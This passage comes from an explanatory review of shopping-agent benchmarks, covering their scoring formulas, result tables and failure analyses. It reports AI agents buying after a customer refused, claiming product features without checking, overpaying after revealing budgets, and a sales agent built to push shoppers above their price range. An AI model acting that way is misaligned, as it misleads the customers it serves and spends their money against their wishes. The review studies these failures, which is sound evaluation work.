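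| 0 or 1 | 215 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 335 | 36.1% |
| 3 or more | 112 | 27.2% |

The total number of requirements has no such effect. Average accuracy was 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine requirements and 43.4% on those with 11 or more, perhaps because an extra plain requirement makes the target easier to find. The wording may not fully explain the fall from 51.8% to 27.2%, because the products also differ between those two groups. A researcher could isolate the effect of wording by rewriting the same queries in plain words and running them again.

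If a customer describes a micro-USB connector and the agent doesn't recognize it, the agent has received the requirement but hasn't understood it. Recognizing the connector is different from inferring a fabric's properties, because the listing states the connector type and the agent only has to interpret the customer's words.

Requirements about reviews had the lowest pass rates of the six kinds. In 376 cases, an agent recommended a product but failed the review check. In 190 of these, it had no review text for the product, because its searches found none or it never searched. Du and colleagues read 104 of the other cases and found that the retrieved reviews supported the required opinion in only 28. In most of the cases they read, the agent had identified what the customer wanted to see in the reviews but recommended the product without finding it.

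### ShopSimulator: a large catalogue and a customer who answers questions

*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the customer, so the agent doesn't have to guess the right trigger word. The researchers, from the Chinese company Alibaba, collected 1.3 million products from its shopping site Taobao. They used about 24,000 of these in the tests, with around 120 similar products in each narrow category. Human annotators wrote each request for one target product and checked that no similar product fully met it.

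In the benchmark's four settings, the agent receives its instructions either all at once or through a conversation, with or without a customer profile. In the conversations, the customer starts with a vague request and gives details only when asked. In one example, a man wants badminton shoes and, when asked, says he would like to spend about 500 yuan and prefers white and blue. According to his profile, he wears size 40 and strongly prefers the brand Yonex. The agent finds a white and blue Yonex pair in his size for 528 yuan, and he agrees to buy it.

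Wang and colleagues score each purchase in three ways. The loose score is WebShop's formula, which averages the requirements. The strict score multiplies them instead:

> strict score = category match × share of attributes matched × share of options matched × (1 if the price is within the limit, otherwise 0)

The success rate counts only purchases that match on everything. Suppose the request has three attributes (cushioned, hard-wearing and genuine), two options (colour and size) and a price limit:

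| Purchase | Loose | Strict | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right except the size | 83% | 50% | No |
| Everything right except the price | 83% | 0% | No |

The strict score treats the price limit as a dealbreaker but still gives half marks for shoes that don't fit. In the badminton example, the score doesn't cover the brand, so an agent could ignore the customer's preference for Yonex without losing points if another pair met the other requirements.

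### Success rates of about a third

Averaged over the four settings, the best model was GPT-5, with a success rate of 32.7%. Wang and colleagues sum up the results by saying that even the best models stay below 40%, which is true of the averages, although GPT-5 reached 40.8% in the simplest setting. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. Five of the 14 show how much the settings matter:

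| Model | Full request | Request and profile | Conversation | Conversation and profile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 36.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.9% | 35.7% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.3% | 32.2% | 38.3% | 25.4% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3% | 29.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 17.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 12.9% |

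GPT-5's average loose score was 59.5%, nearly twice its success rate, so many of its purchases were close but wrong in some detail.

Wang and colleagues describe a consistent drop in performance when the agent has to learn the requirements through conversation. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B did score lower, but Claude Sonnet 4 improved by eight points without a profile, and DeepSeek-R1 by four. The simulated customer may have helped these two models, because it is instructed to refuse a purchase until the agent has heard every requirement. An agent that tries to buy too early therefore gets another chance.

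In conversations without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a published success rate of 29.1% and a strict score of 23.8%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because every success earns a strict score of 100%, so the average strict score can't be lower than the success rate.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the mistakes in Claude Sonnet 4's failed runs. When the agent was selecting products and options, its most common error was clicking on something that broke a requirement the customer had already stated. This happened in 12.3% of these steps, though some of the clicks may not have led to a purchase. The next most common error, choosing an option without confirming an important detail, occurred in 2.7%.

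The errors at the moment of purchase look much worse. In 45.6% of purchase steps the agent bought without confirming the details, and in 31.3% it bought after the customer had turned the product down or changed the request. But the agent's prompt, which Wang and colleagues print in full, contains conflicting instructions. The agent must not buy after a refusal, but it must also buy the most suitable product before the conversation ends, without asking, even if the customer has found nothing satisfactory. Some of these purchases may therefore have followed the instructions. An agent shopping for a real customer should buy nothing if the customer finds nothing satisfactory, but in this test an agent that buys nothing scores zero.

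In 55.8% of the failed runs with a customer profile, the agent ignored relevant information about the customer. In 35.7% it read too much into that information, for example by treating a general liking as a strict requirement, and in another 8.8% it confused what the customer usually likes with what they needed this time. Telling the agent only to take the profile more seriously could reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

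Training can also change whether an agent more often over-interprets the profile or ignores it. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful runs by GPT-4.1, the share of runs in which it over-interpreted the profile fell from 31.9% to 21.4%, but the share in which it ignored the profile rose from 27.8% to 41.5%. Adding reinforcement learning with the strict score as the reward cut both, to 13.7% and 8.2%. The success rate for requests with a profile rose from 17.2% to 57.3%.

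### How often the simulated customer was to blame

A failed purchase isn't the agent's fault if the simulated customer misstated the request. Wang and colleagues found that the customer added a new preference in 3.7% of failed runs, distorted the original request in 2.9%, and left out something important in 0.4%. Together, these errors explain about 7% of failures.

They also had human experts play the customer in 20 cases. Three of the four models they tested had the same success rate with a human as with the simulated customer, and the fourth differed by about three points. This is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference. An agent could also have the same success rate with both customers but succeed in different cases.

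### RealWorldShop: which instruction counts after a change

ShopSimulator's customers reveal a fixed goal bit by bit. In *RealWorldShop*, a benchmark from the Chinese retailer JD.com published in September 2026, customers can also change their requirements. The agent sees part of the customer's profile, mostly long-term preferences, and has to learn the rest in conversation. The language model Kimi-K2.6 plays the customer, and GPT-5.5 judges the result.

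Each requirement has one of three strengths. One customer wants better lighting in his child's study:

- **Hard:** the light must fit an opening of 75 mm in the ceiling, which he can't enlarge.
- **Soft:** he would like low glare and accurate colours.
- **Negotiable:** he might also buy drawing tools and household supplies, but they can wait.

The hard requirement is a dealbreaker. The other two kinds affect how the agent should rank and explain its suggestions, and the difference between them is small.

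The strength of a requirement can also depend on the catalogue. If the product data doesn't support a detail in a profile, the researchers make that detail soft or negotiable. This avoids requests that nobody could check, but a real customer with a nut allergy must avoid nuts even if the listings leave out allergens.

When a customer changes a requirement, their latest statement replaces the earlier one on the same point, just as current needs outrank long-term preferences. Everything the customer hasn't changed still applies, and a product they have rejected stays rejected unless they reconsider it. The agent must recheck the products it found under the old requirements.

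In the four-backpack example, suppose the agent has suggested bag B at $75. If the customer lowers the budget from $80 to $65, the agent should switch to A, which costs $60. It shouldn't offer C, because the bag must still hold the laptop. If the customer instead raises the budget to $100, B is still acceptable and D becomes acceptable too. The agent should also search again, because its first search may have left out other bags over $80.

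One of the benchmark's example failures involves the study light. The agent suggests a light that needs an 85 mm opening. The customer explains that his opening is 75 mm and that he can't cut it again. The agent replies that it understands, then recommends the same light because it is brighter. The agent should have dropped the light, just as it should if the customer had changed a requirement rather than mentioned a new one.

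### Better at asking than at remembering

The judge scores clarification (asking for missing information), state tracking (remembering what the customer has said) and constraint updating (acting on changes) from 0 to 2:

| Model | Success rate | Clarification | State tracking | Constraint updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 1.68 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 67% | 1.54 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
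| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55% | 1.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 1.21 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Every model was better at asking questions than at using the answers. These scores are fairly trustworthy, since the judge agreed with human annotators in 93% to 96% of sessions on all three scores. The success rate needs more careful interpretation. It measures whether the conversation reached a purchase decision the customer could act on. Under its instructions, the judge should mark a session down for breaking a hard requirement but doesn't have to fail it.

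State tracking averaged 0.23 in sessions where the customer left without deciding and 0.98 in the others. Clarification scores differed less, at 1.25 and 1.43. The researchers conclude that customers leave mainly because the agent fails to keep track of what they have said. This is plausible because the simulated customer's prompt allows an impatient customer to give up after repeated failures. But the judge's input also includes how each session ended, which could lower its scores for sessions where the customer left.

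The researchers got better evidence by changing the agent. They added a separate record of current requirements, rejected products and outdated suggestions, along with a rule for choosing the next step, a product search tied to the current requirements, and a final check on each reply. These additions raised the untrained Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 55% to 71%. With training as well, it reached 82%. Removing only the record from this trained version lowered its success rate to 61%, slightly below the 65% that training achieved without any of the additions. The customer's words were in the conversation in every version, so the agent without the record failed to use information it had.

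The gains covered every kind of change:

| What the customer does | Original Qwen3.5-27B | Trained, with all additions |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a requirement more specific | 63% | 88% |
| Changes a requirement | 55% | 83% |
| Overrides a long-term preference | 51% | 75% |
| Rejects a suggestion | 50% | 78% |

Overriding a long-term preference remained the hardest case for the improved agent. The preference still describes the customer and will apply again next time, so the agent has to set it aside without deleting it.

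### Shopping Companion: preferences from earlier conversations

Some assistants keep a history of past chats instead of a profile. *Shopping Companion*, from March 2026, hides the customer's preferences in a history of about 56 conversations, most of them about other things, such as recipes or birthday plans. The agent searches the history for preferences and then looks for products. GPT-5 found 74% of the preferences and made a successful recommendation in 64.5% of the 200 test tasks.

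The researchers also gave GPT-5 the relevant past conversations, so it no longer had to find the preferences itself. This raised its success rate to 79% and cut its failures by about two fifths, but it still failed 42 times, compared with 71 before.

A language model classified 69 failed runs and attributed seven to invented preferences and seven to skipped steps. The researchers count these 14 as early errors that misdirected the later search, but they make up only a fifth of the failures. That share may be too low, because a run can go wrong in several places and a classifier limited to one label may pick a later mistake that is easier to see. The experiment is better evidence because it shows what happens when the problem is gone, although removing dozens of irrelevant chats may also have helped GPT-5 by leaving it less text to process.

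The most common label, applied to 27 of the 69 runs, was for claiming that a product had some feature without opening its page to check. In these runs the agent may have known the requirement and assumed that the product met it.

### Did the agent ignore the requirement or never learn it?

Suppose an agent buys a white charger for the customer whose profile requires black. The log shows whether the agent opened the profile. If it didn't, it never learned about the colour, so the purchase could be consistent with everything it knew. Skipping the profile is still a mistake if the agent was told to read it.

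If the agent did open the profile, the researcher can copy the conversation at the point just before the purchase and ask the copy to list the customer's requirements and the charger's colour. The original run continues undisturbed, which matters because the question could remind the agent of what it had forgotten. The answers separate four causes that lead to the same wrong purchase:

| What the researcher finds | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
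|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the profile | It never learned the requirement | Make it read the profile before searching |
| It opened the profile, but its list leaves out black | It lost track of the requirement | Keep a separate record of requirements |
| It lists black and believes the charger is black | It didn't check the product | Make it open the product page |
| It lists black and knows the charger is white | It ignored the requirement | Block purchases that break a dealbreaker |

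The final row counts as ignoring the requirement only if a suitable black charger existed. If none did, the agent's mistake was buying at all, or buying without telling the customer about the conflict, unless the benchmark forced a purchase and so left it no better option.

A correct purchase needs checking too, as the USB requirement in the charger task shows. If the catalogue has black and white chargers that are otherwise identical, the researcher can change only "black" to "white" in the profile and run the task again. An agent that uses the profile will switch colours, so one that buys the black charger both times got the first purchase right by luck. Each version needs several runs to rule out chance differences.

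## Budgets: overspending, coupons and purchases that are allowed but inferior

A budget is the easiest dealbreaker to check because a program can compare the price with the limit, without a model judge or product knowledge. Overspending also can't be explained by a vague listing. But scores for keeping to a budget still depend on details such as delivery fees, the order in which coupons apply, and whether the customer meant "at most $300" or "around $300".

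### Haggling with a fixed limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models negotiate with one another over 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. They collected the retail price of each product and asked GPT-4o to estimate its wholesale cost. Both agents receive the retail price. The buyer also receives its budget, and the seller receives the wholesale cost. The buyer's prompt tells it to get the lowest possible price, never exceed the budget, and reject any offer it can't afford. After each round, GPT-4o extracts the seller's latest price and classifies the buyer's response as accepting, rejecting or continuing. Each negotiation lasts at most 30 rounds.

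The buyer faces each product with five different budgets. For a Toyota Camry, they work out as follows:

| Budget level | Rule | Budget for the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of the retail price | $32,394 |
| Retail | The retail price | $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,295.50 |
| Wholesale | The wholesale cost | $21,596 |
| Low | 80% of the wholesale cost | $17,276.80 |

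At the lowest budget level, no deal is possible because the seller must not go below $21,596, so the buyer should walk away. At the wholesale level, only a price of exactly $21,596 would suit both sides.

A deal is out of budget if the final price is above the buyer's limit:

> out-of-budget rate = deals above the budget ÷ all negotiations

Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, played both roles:

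| Model | Out-of-budget rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

These rates include the two highest budget levels, where no buyer overspent. If the negotiations were spread evenly over the five levels, the rates for the three lower levels would be about two thirds higher, roughly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% for GPT-3.5. This may be why the paper's text says both models overspend in more than 10% of all cases, although its table gives 6.25% for GPT-3.5.

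The rate also has two limitations. First, a negotiation that runs out of rounds counts as a rejection, so an agent that never decides is scored the same as one that refuses the deal. Negotiations ran out of rounds most often with weaker buyers on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Second, GPT-4o is instructed to ignore extras when it extracts the price. A buyer with a $16,000 budget who accepts a $15,500 car and a $1,200 warranty would therefore pass, even though the total is $16,700.

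### Buyers who settle too early

The buyer had to stay within its budget and also get the lowest possible price. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept an offer as soon as it fell below that budget. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget levels.

Some of that difference is unavoidable. The Camry buyer needs a discount of at least 10% to stay within the mid-level budget and 20% to stay within the wholesale budget, so even an agent that always takes the first affordable price will get larger discounts on a tight budget. Comparing only the high and retail levels would be fairer, because neither requires a discount.

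Some buyers with high budgets paid more than the retail price even though their prompt included it, which is stronger evidence of poor bargaining. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget early and the buyer revealed it. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer accepted. According to the paper, the prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary. But the full prompt in the paper's appendix contains only a general rule against revealing thoughts or strategy, so some of these buyers may not have broken an explicit instruction. The out-of-budget rate doesn't count these purchases, because the price was within the buyer's budget.

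A buyer's results also depend heavily on the seller. The average discount varied by 14.9 points between seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points between buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, avoids this problem by replacing the second model with a fixed program. It ran 13 agents through the same 1,800 price negotiations, as buyers or sellers. The researchers know the program's hidden limit, so they can calculate how good each deal was. Suppose the buyer can pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $80. Prices of $85 and $99 are both within the budget, but $85 gives the buyer $15 of the $20 at stake, or 75%, while $99 gives it only $1, or 5%.

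In some negotiations no price suits both sides, and Zhang and colleagues report separately how often an agent makes a deal anyway. They also report how often it breaks a critical rule, but that figure doesn't measure overspending alone, because it includes invalid actions as well as deals beyond the agent's own limit. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained and how well they followed the rules. To find out why an agent gets poor prices, the researchers can tell it the other side's hidden limit. If a buyer still pays $99 after learning that the seller would accept $80, the problem is its bargaining rather than missing information.

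### When coupons decide whether a basket fits

When a shop offers coupons, the agent has to work out the final price before comparing it with the budget. *ComboShoppingBench*, published by JD.com researchers in August 2026, has 291 tasks of this kind. The agent fills a basket with items such as a phone and matching accessories, or a meal for a group, and chooses from five or six coupons. The budget applies to the final payment, including delivery.

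To make sure that every task has a solution, the researchers first had an agent find a suitable basket. They then created the coupons, calculated the lowest price for that basket, and set the budget around that price. The agent being tested can choose a different basket. Because every request can be met, the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would buy nothing if no basket qualified.

Suppose the items in a basket cost 150 yuan. One coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 120 yuan, and another takes 10% off, up to a maximum of 20 yuan. Delivery costs 5 yuan. Under the benchmark's rules, fixed reductions come before percentages:

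| | Correct order | Percentage first |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 150 | 150 |
| After the first coupon | 130 | 135 |
| After the second coupon | 117 | 115 |
| With delivery | **122** | **120** |

If the customer's limit is 120 yuan, this basket is 2 yuan too expensive, but an agent that applies the coupons in the wrong order will calculate a total of exactly 120. If the limit is 125 yuan, the basket fits only with both coupons, because it would cost 135 or 140 yuan with just one. The agent can't just use every coupon, because about 70% of them belong to groups from which the customer may use only one.

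The researchers tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning. Averaged over these 22 configurations, the share of responses within the budget depended on how the customer had worded it:

| Budget wording | Within the budget |
|---|---|
| An upper limit | 85% |
| A range | 87% |
| "Around" an amount | 49% |

When the budget was an upper limit, a response could fail only by costing too much or by lacking a usable order. About 1% of all responses contained no basket, so agents overspent in up to 15% of these tasks. When the budget was "around" an amount, 36% of responses were too cheap, which leaves at most 15% that were too expensive.

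With extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro met the budget in 87% of all tasks, GPT-5.5 in 86% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 80%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 met it in only 62%. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning, dropping from 75% to 63%. It used the calculator about 1.2 times per task instead of 4.2 and made more arithmetic mistakes. It also found the best coupons for its basket in only 27% of tasks, down from 64% without reasoning.

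Missing the best coupons is a separate failure in this benchmark. A customer with a 150-yuan limit could afford the basket above with only one coupon, but would pay 13 or 18 yuan more than necessary.

### What "around 300 yuan" means

*ComboShoppingBench* derives all three kinds of budget from the same calculation. In one example, the lowest price the researchers' agent found for the basket is 298.14 yuan. The researchers add and subtract 15%, then round outward to get a range of 250 to 350 yuan. The customer may ask to pay no more than 350 yuan, between 250 and 350 yuan, or around 300 yuan. A 240-yuan basket meets the first budget but fails the other two.

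The 15% comes from a survey in which 35 people gave the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" a given amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above that amount. For 300 yuan, the median upper limit would be 339 yuan, so the benchmark's limit of 350 yuan is more than at least half of the respondents would call "about 300".

The results suggest that agents treat "around" as an upper limit. With that wording, 49% of responses were within the range and 36% were below it, so 85% did not exceed the top of the range. The percentage was the same for requests with an explicit upper limit.

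Whether spending well under budget is a mistake depends on the customer. The researchers argue that a much cheaper basket may mean lower quality or fewer items. But a model judge separately checks whether the basket meets the request, and the survey covered what "about" means, not whether people would mind paying less. A customer who gets everything they asked for at 240 yuan instead of 300 may be delighted, but might not be if they are buying a gift at a price agreed with friends.

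The choice greatly affects the scores, because underspending on "around" requests accounts for roughly two fifths of all budget failures in the benchmark. An agent's overall budget score can therefore make it seem more likely to overspend than it is.

### How a permitted purchase scored 0.714

A purchase can also be within the budget but still be wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the $91 product (quality 82) over the $108 one (quality 96) in the $140 task from Fan and colleagues.

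*Agentic Commerce World* gives each task a set of checks with different weights:

> score = sum of (weight × result of the check) ÷ sum of the weights

The result is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For this purchase, the checks were:

| Check | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected the price and warranty limits | 0.214 | Pass | 0.214 |
| Dropped the optional search filters in the right order | 0.286 | Pass | 0.286 |
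| Recorded both qualifying products | 0.214 | Pass | 0.214 |
| Put quality first | 0.286 | Fail | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.000** | | **0.714** |

The optional filters were for same-day delivery and pickup. The agent found nothing when it searched with both, so it removed the pickup filter, then the same-day delivery filter, and found the two products.

This purchase would score full marks under CustomerSim's formula and zero under a test that accepted only the best product. Partial credit is more informative because it shows where the agent went wrong. The agent found and recorded the better product but then chose the other one, so improving its search wouldn't help.

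But 0.714 doesn't measure how good the purchase was. Half the points are for the search, and the score would be the same if the better product had a quality score of 83 instead of 96. The weights also don't match the customer's priorities, because respecting both hard limits earns fewer points than putting quality first. By the formula alone, an agent that searched correctly and then bought a poor product for $150 would still score 0.5.

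To test whether their results depend on the weights, Fan and colleagues gave every check in a task the same weight. This changed each model's average on their 200 main tasks by at most 1.8 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. With equal weights, Claude's score for this purchase would rise to 0.75, and an agent could still make up for a broken limit by searching well. It would be clearer to report first how often an agent respects every dealbreaker, and then how often it picks the best of the products that remain.

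The benchmark's failure analysis also puts broken constraints and inferior selections in a single category, "Choice". All 72 runs that fell short of full marks on tasks with several items are in this category, so readers can't tell how many of those agents went over budget.

A second set of 60 tasks, which requires agents to search 785,022 listings, gives separate scores for two relevant skills:

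| Model | Putting hard limits before preferences | Keeping to a total budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 90% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13% | 39% |

These scores include partial credit, so 70% doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within budget 70% of the time. The 60 tasks cover 18 skills, about three per skill, so one bad run can change a score a lot. The gaps at the bottom of the table are still large enough to examine. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% on tasks that involved weighing preferences against one another, so its trouble may be combining preferences with hard limits.

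### When overspending counts as a success

For a company that wants to sell more, a customer who goes over budget can be a good result. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents*, built a test called CSales, which scores sales agents partly on how often they persuade simulated shoppers to choose something more expensive than planned:

> Sales-Win-Rate = accepted items above the expected price range ÷ all accepted items

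The simulated shoppers come from Amazon reviews. GPT-4 inferred each customer's tastes and reasons for buying, and the researchers estimated the expected price range from the prices of products the customer had bought. Four sales agents then tried to sell them clothing:

| Sales agent | Shoppers who accepted an item | Share of accepted items above the range | Above-range acceptances, as a share of all shoppers |
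|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCRS | 28.6% | 15.4% | 4% |
| MACRS | 33.4% | 36.4% | 12% |
| PC-CRS | 28.0% | 71.9% | 20% |
| CSI | 47.8% | 84.9% | 41% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The researchers built the CSI agent to compare a cheaper item with a more expensive one and argue for the more expensive one. For electronics, its Sales-Win-Rate was 79.1%, compared with 13.6% for ChatCRS. Sales-Win-Rate therefore reflects the seller's methods at least as much as the shopper's discipline.

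The shoppers' prompt doesn't make the expected range a hard limit. It gives the range as part of the profile and adds that the shopper's willingness to buy "can be influenced by the recommender's explanation", so a shopper that is persuaded by a good sales pitch is following its instructions. If the range were a dealbreaker, CustomerSim would count all these purchases as wrong acceptances.

Some of the ranges are also implausibly narrow. One shopper expects to pay between $29.99 and $31.92 for something warm to wear in winter and chooses a $54.50 pullover, 71% above the top of the range. Another expects to pay $17.75 to $18.75 for a T-shirt and buys one for $21.99, 17% over. The two purchases count equally. A customer who once paid $32 for a sweater hasn't ruled out paying $35, so it would help to report how far above the range each purchase was.

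Kim and colleagues compared the simulated shoppers' decisions with human judgements and found about 89% to 96% agreement. However, they asked people only about recommendations the shoppers had accepted, so they couldn't tell whether the shoppers reject things a person would buy. The human judges also weren't spending their own money, which may have made them less concerned about price.

### Ceiling or target?

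These studies use "budget" to mean different things. For Zhu and colleagues it is a ceiling, and the buyer should pay as little as possible. In Claude's task it is also a ceiling, but the agent gets no credit for saving money. In *ComboShoppingBench* it can be a target, and in CSales it is an expectation, which a seller may change.

The two products in Claude's task show how much this matters. The table uses a tolerance of 15% for "around":

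| Instruction about price | Right choice |
|---|---|
| At most $140, with the best quality | The $108 product |
| At most $140, as cheap as possible | The $91 product |
| At most $140, with no other preference | Either |
| Around $100 | Either |
| Around $140 | Neither, because both are too cheap |

The last row looks odd, and few customers would want an agent to reject a good product for being $32 cheaper than expected. An agent that is unsure is safer treating the figure as a ceiling. The customer can usually spend more later, but may be unable to afford a purchase that went over the limit. The agent should still mention that a better product was available at a higher price, in case the customer had a certain standard in mind.

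A simulated shopper's budget can be flexible, as Barbara's was in the Orange study. But unless the persona includes a spending limit, nobody can tell whether paying $54.50 instead of $32 is good role-play or overspending.

A researcher can test whether an agent understands the difference by keeping the shop and the request the same and changing only the wording of the budget. *ComboShoppingBench* comes close, but it gives each task only one of the three wordings, chosen effectively at random. Running every task with all three would show whether an agent changes its basket when "no more than 350 yuan" becomes "around 300 yuan".

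## ABxLab, ACES and CAVEAT: do instructions still decide the choice when the store changes?

A researcher can also keep the customer's request the same and change the store. Suppose a customer wants a bag that holds a 16-inch laptop and costs at most $80, and the agent buys bag A. If the shop then swaps the positions of bag A and bag B on the page, nothing that matters to the customer has changed, so an agent that now buys bag B is choosing by position.

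Both bags are in the acceptable set, so neither purchase breaks an instruction, and the page layout determined which one the agent bought. This is harmless if the two bags suit the customer equally well, but not if the customer asked for the cheapest one. ABxLab and ACES mostly test the first situation, and CAVEAT tests the second.

### How to read an effect in percentage points

Suppose two bags are equally good, and over 100 runs the agent buys each of them 50 times. The researcher adds a "best seller" label to one bag and repeats the test. The agent now buys the labelled bag 80 times and the other bag 20 times. The labelled bag's share has risen from 50% to 80%, an effect of 30 percentage points. Comparing the two bags within the second test gives a difference of 60 points. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so readers need to check which comparison a study makes.

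Averages can also hide an effect completely. If an agent always buys the first of two bags it sees, and the researcher alternates their order, it will buy each bag half the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) points out that this 50% looks like indifference, so the researcher has to analyse the results by position as well as by product.

### ABxLab: a choice between two products

ABxLab is a program that edits web pages before a shopping agent reads them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it to run more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

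In each trial, the agent has two similar products open in separate tabs and must add one to the cart. In the main tests, the customer has stated no preferences. The researchers made 50 pairs of products and ten labels, such as "This product is a best seller!", and put each label on the first product, the second or neither. They then repeated the tests with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after editing the pages to make the prices equal too.

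The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of a purchase, in percentage points:

| | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, equal ratings | Labelled | Labelled, equal ratings and prices | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 | −47 |
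| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 | −13 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 93 |
| People | 5 | 9 | | 10 | | |

Several effects are more like the 60-point lead in the example than rises from an even split, which couldn't exceed 50 points. GPT-4.1 Nano's 93 points would mean that it bought the first product in about 96% of trials and the second in about 4%. A negative number in the last column means that the model favoured the product it viewed second.

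Cherep and colleagues describe the models as "strongly biased choosers". This fits the effects of order, because the order of two tabs is unrelated to the products. It is too harsh for the effects of price and ratings, because a customer who states no preferences would probably want the cheaper or better-rated of two similar products. Some of the labels are also good reasons to buy. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item. The label with the largest effect marked the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, and a good shopping agent would not ignore a genuine expert recommendation.

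The models also seem to follow a strict order of priority. In the original pairs, most chose mainly by rating. When the ratings were equal, they chose mainly by price, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93. The size of the price difference had little effect. Even when one product cost twice as much as the other, the models were only modestly more likely to choose the cheaper one.

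### Are people really more consistent?

Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs. On average, labels changed their choices by about 10 points, and the effects of price, rating and order were too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect across all four features was about 7 points for people and at least 13 for every model. But on the original pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to labels than people did, so Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that the models are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured does not hold for labels alone.

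The human average may also hide strict individual rules. Suppose 15 participants always bought the cheaper product and the other 15 always bought the more expensive one, expecting better quality. The average effect of price would be zero, even though price decided every choice. Each person made enough choices for the researchers to estimate their individual sensitivity, and comparing a single model with those estimates would be fairer.

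### "Tight budget" as a rule

In another test, six of the models received a sentence about the customer, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts." On the project's website, Cherep and colleagues write that such preferences "act almost like hard rules". An expert-recommendation label made almost no difference when the models were told that the customer distrusted experts. When told that the customer valued experts, they nearly always bought the recommended product and largely ignored price and ratings.

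A shopping agent should follow its user's preferences, but it can take them too literally. A customer on a tight budget might happily pay $2 more for a bag with much better reviews. An agent that always buys the cheaper bag has turned a preference into a rule the customer never gave. The agents in ShopSimulator that read too much into a customer's profile made a similar mistake.

The same habit could produce both this strictness and the seemingly contradictory leniency of CustomerSim's shoppers, which often bought products that broke their dealbreakers. Suppose the customer can spend at most $80, and the shop offers bag D for $95 and another bag for $120. An agent that ranks products by price will buy D. In ABxLab this looks like perfect attention to the budget, because the agent had to buy something and chose the cheaper bag. In CustomerSim it would be a wrong acceptance, because the shopper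 could have left without buying.

Unlike CustomerSim, ABxLab also has no salesperson whose encouragement might affect the decision. Most of its profiles mention only one preference, while CustomerSim's shoppers have to remember several requirements throughout a conversation. To find out which difference matters, a researcher could add a "buy neither" option to ABxLab, replace "tight budget" with an exact limit, and offer two products that both exceed it. If the agents still bought the cheaper one, the leniency wouldn't depend on a salesperson.

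### ACES: simple instructions on a page of eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated shop called ACES. The shop displays eight products on one page, in two rows of four. The agent chooses from a screenshot without opening any product pages.

The researchers first gave the agent one simple requirement: a budget, a colour or a brand. Only one of the eight products met it, and they shuffled the products' positions for each trial. The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always chose the right product, wherever it appeared.

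The agents did worse when nobody told them what to look for. In these tests, the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, so there was no reason to choose any of the other seven. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest product in about 9% of trials when the price difference was small. With a rating advantage of only 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong product in 29% of trials and GPT-4o in 72%. An agent choosing at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time. Errors became less common as the differences grew. These are 2025 models, and missing a 1% discount costs very little.

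### What a better position is worth

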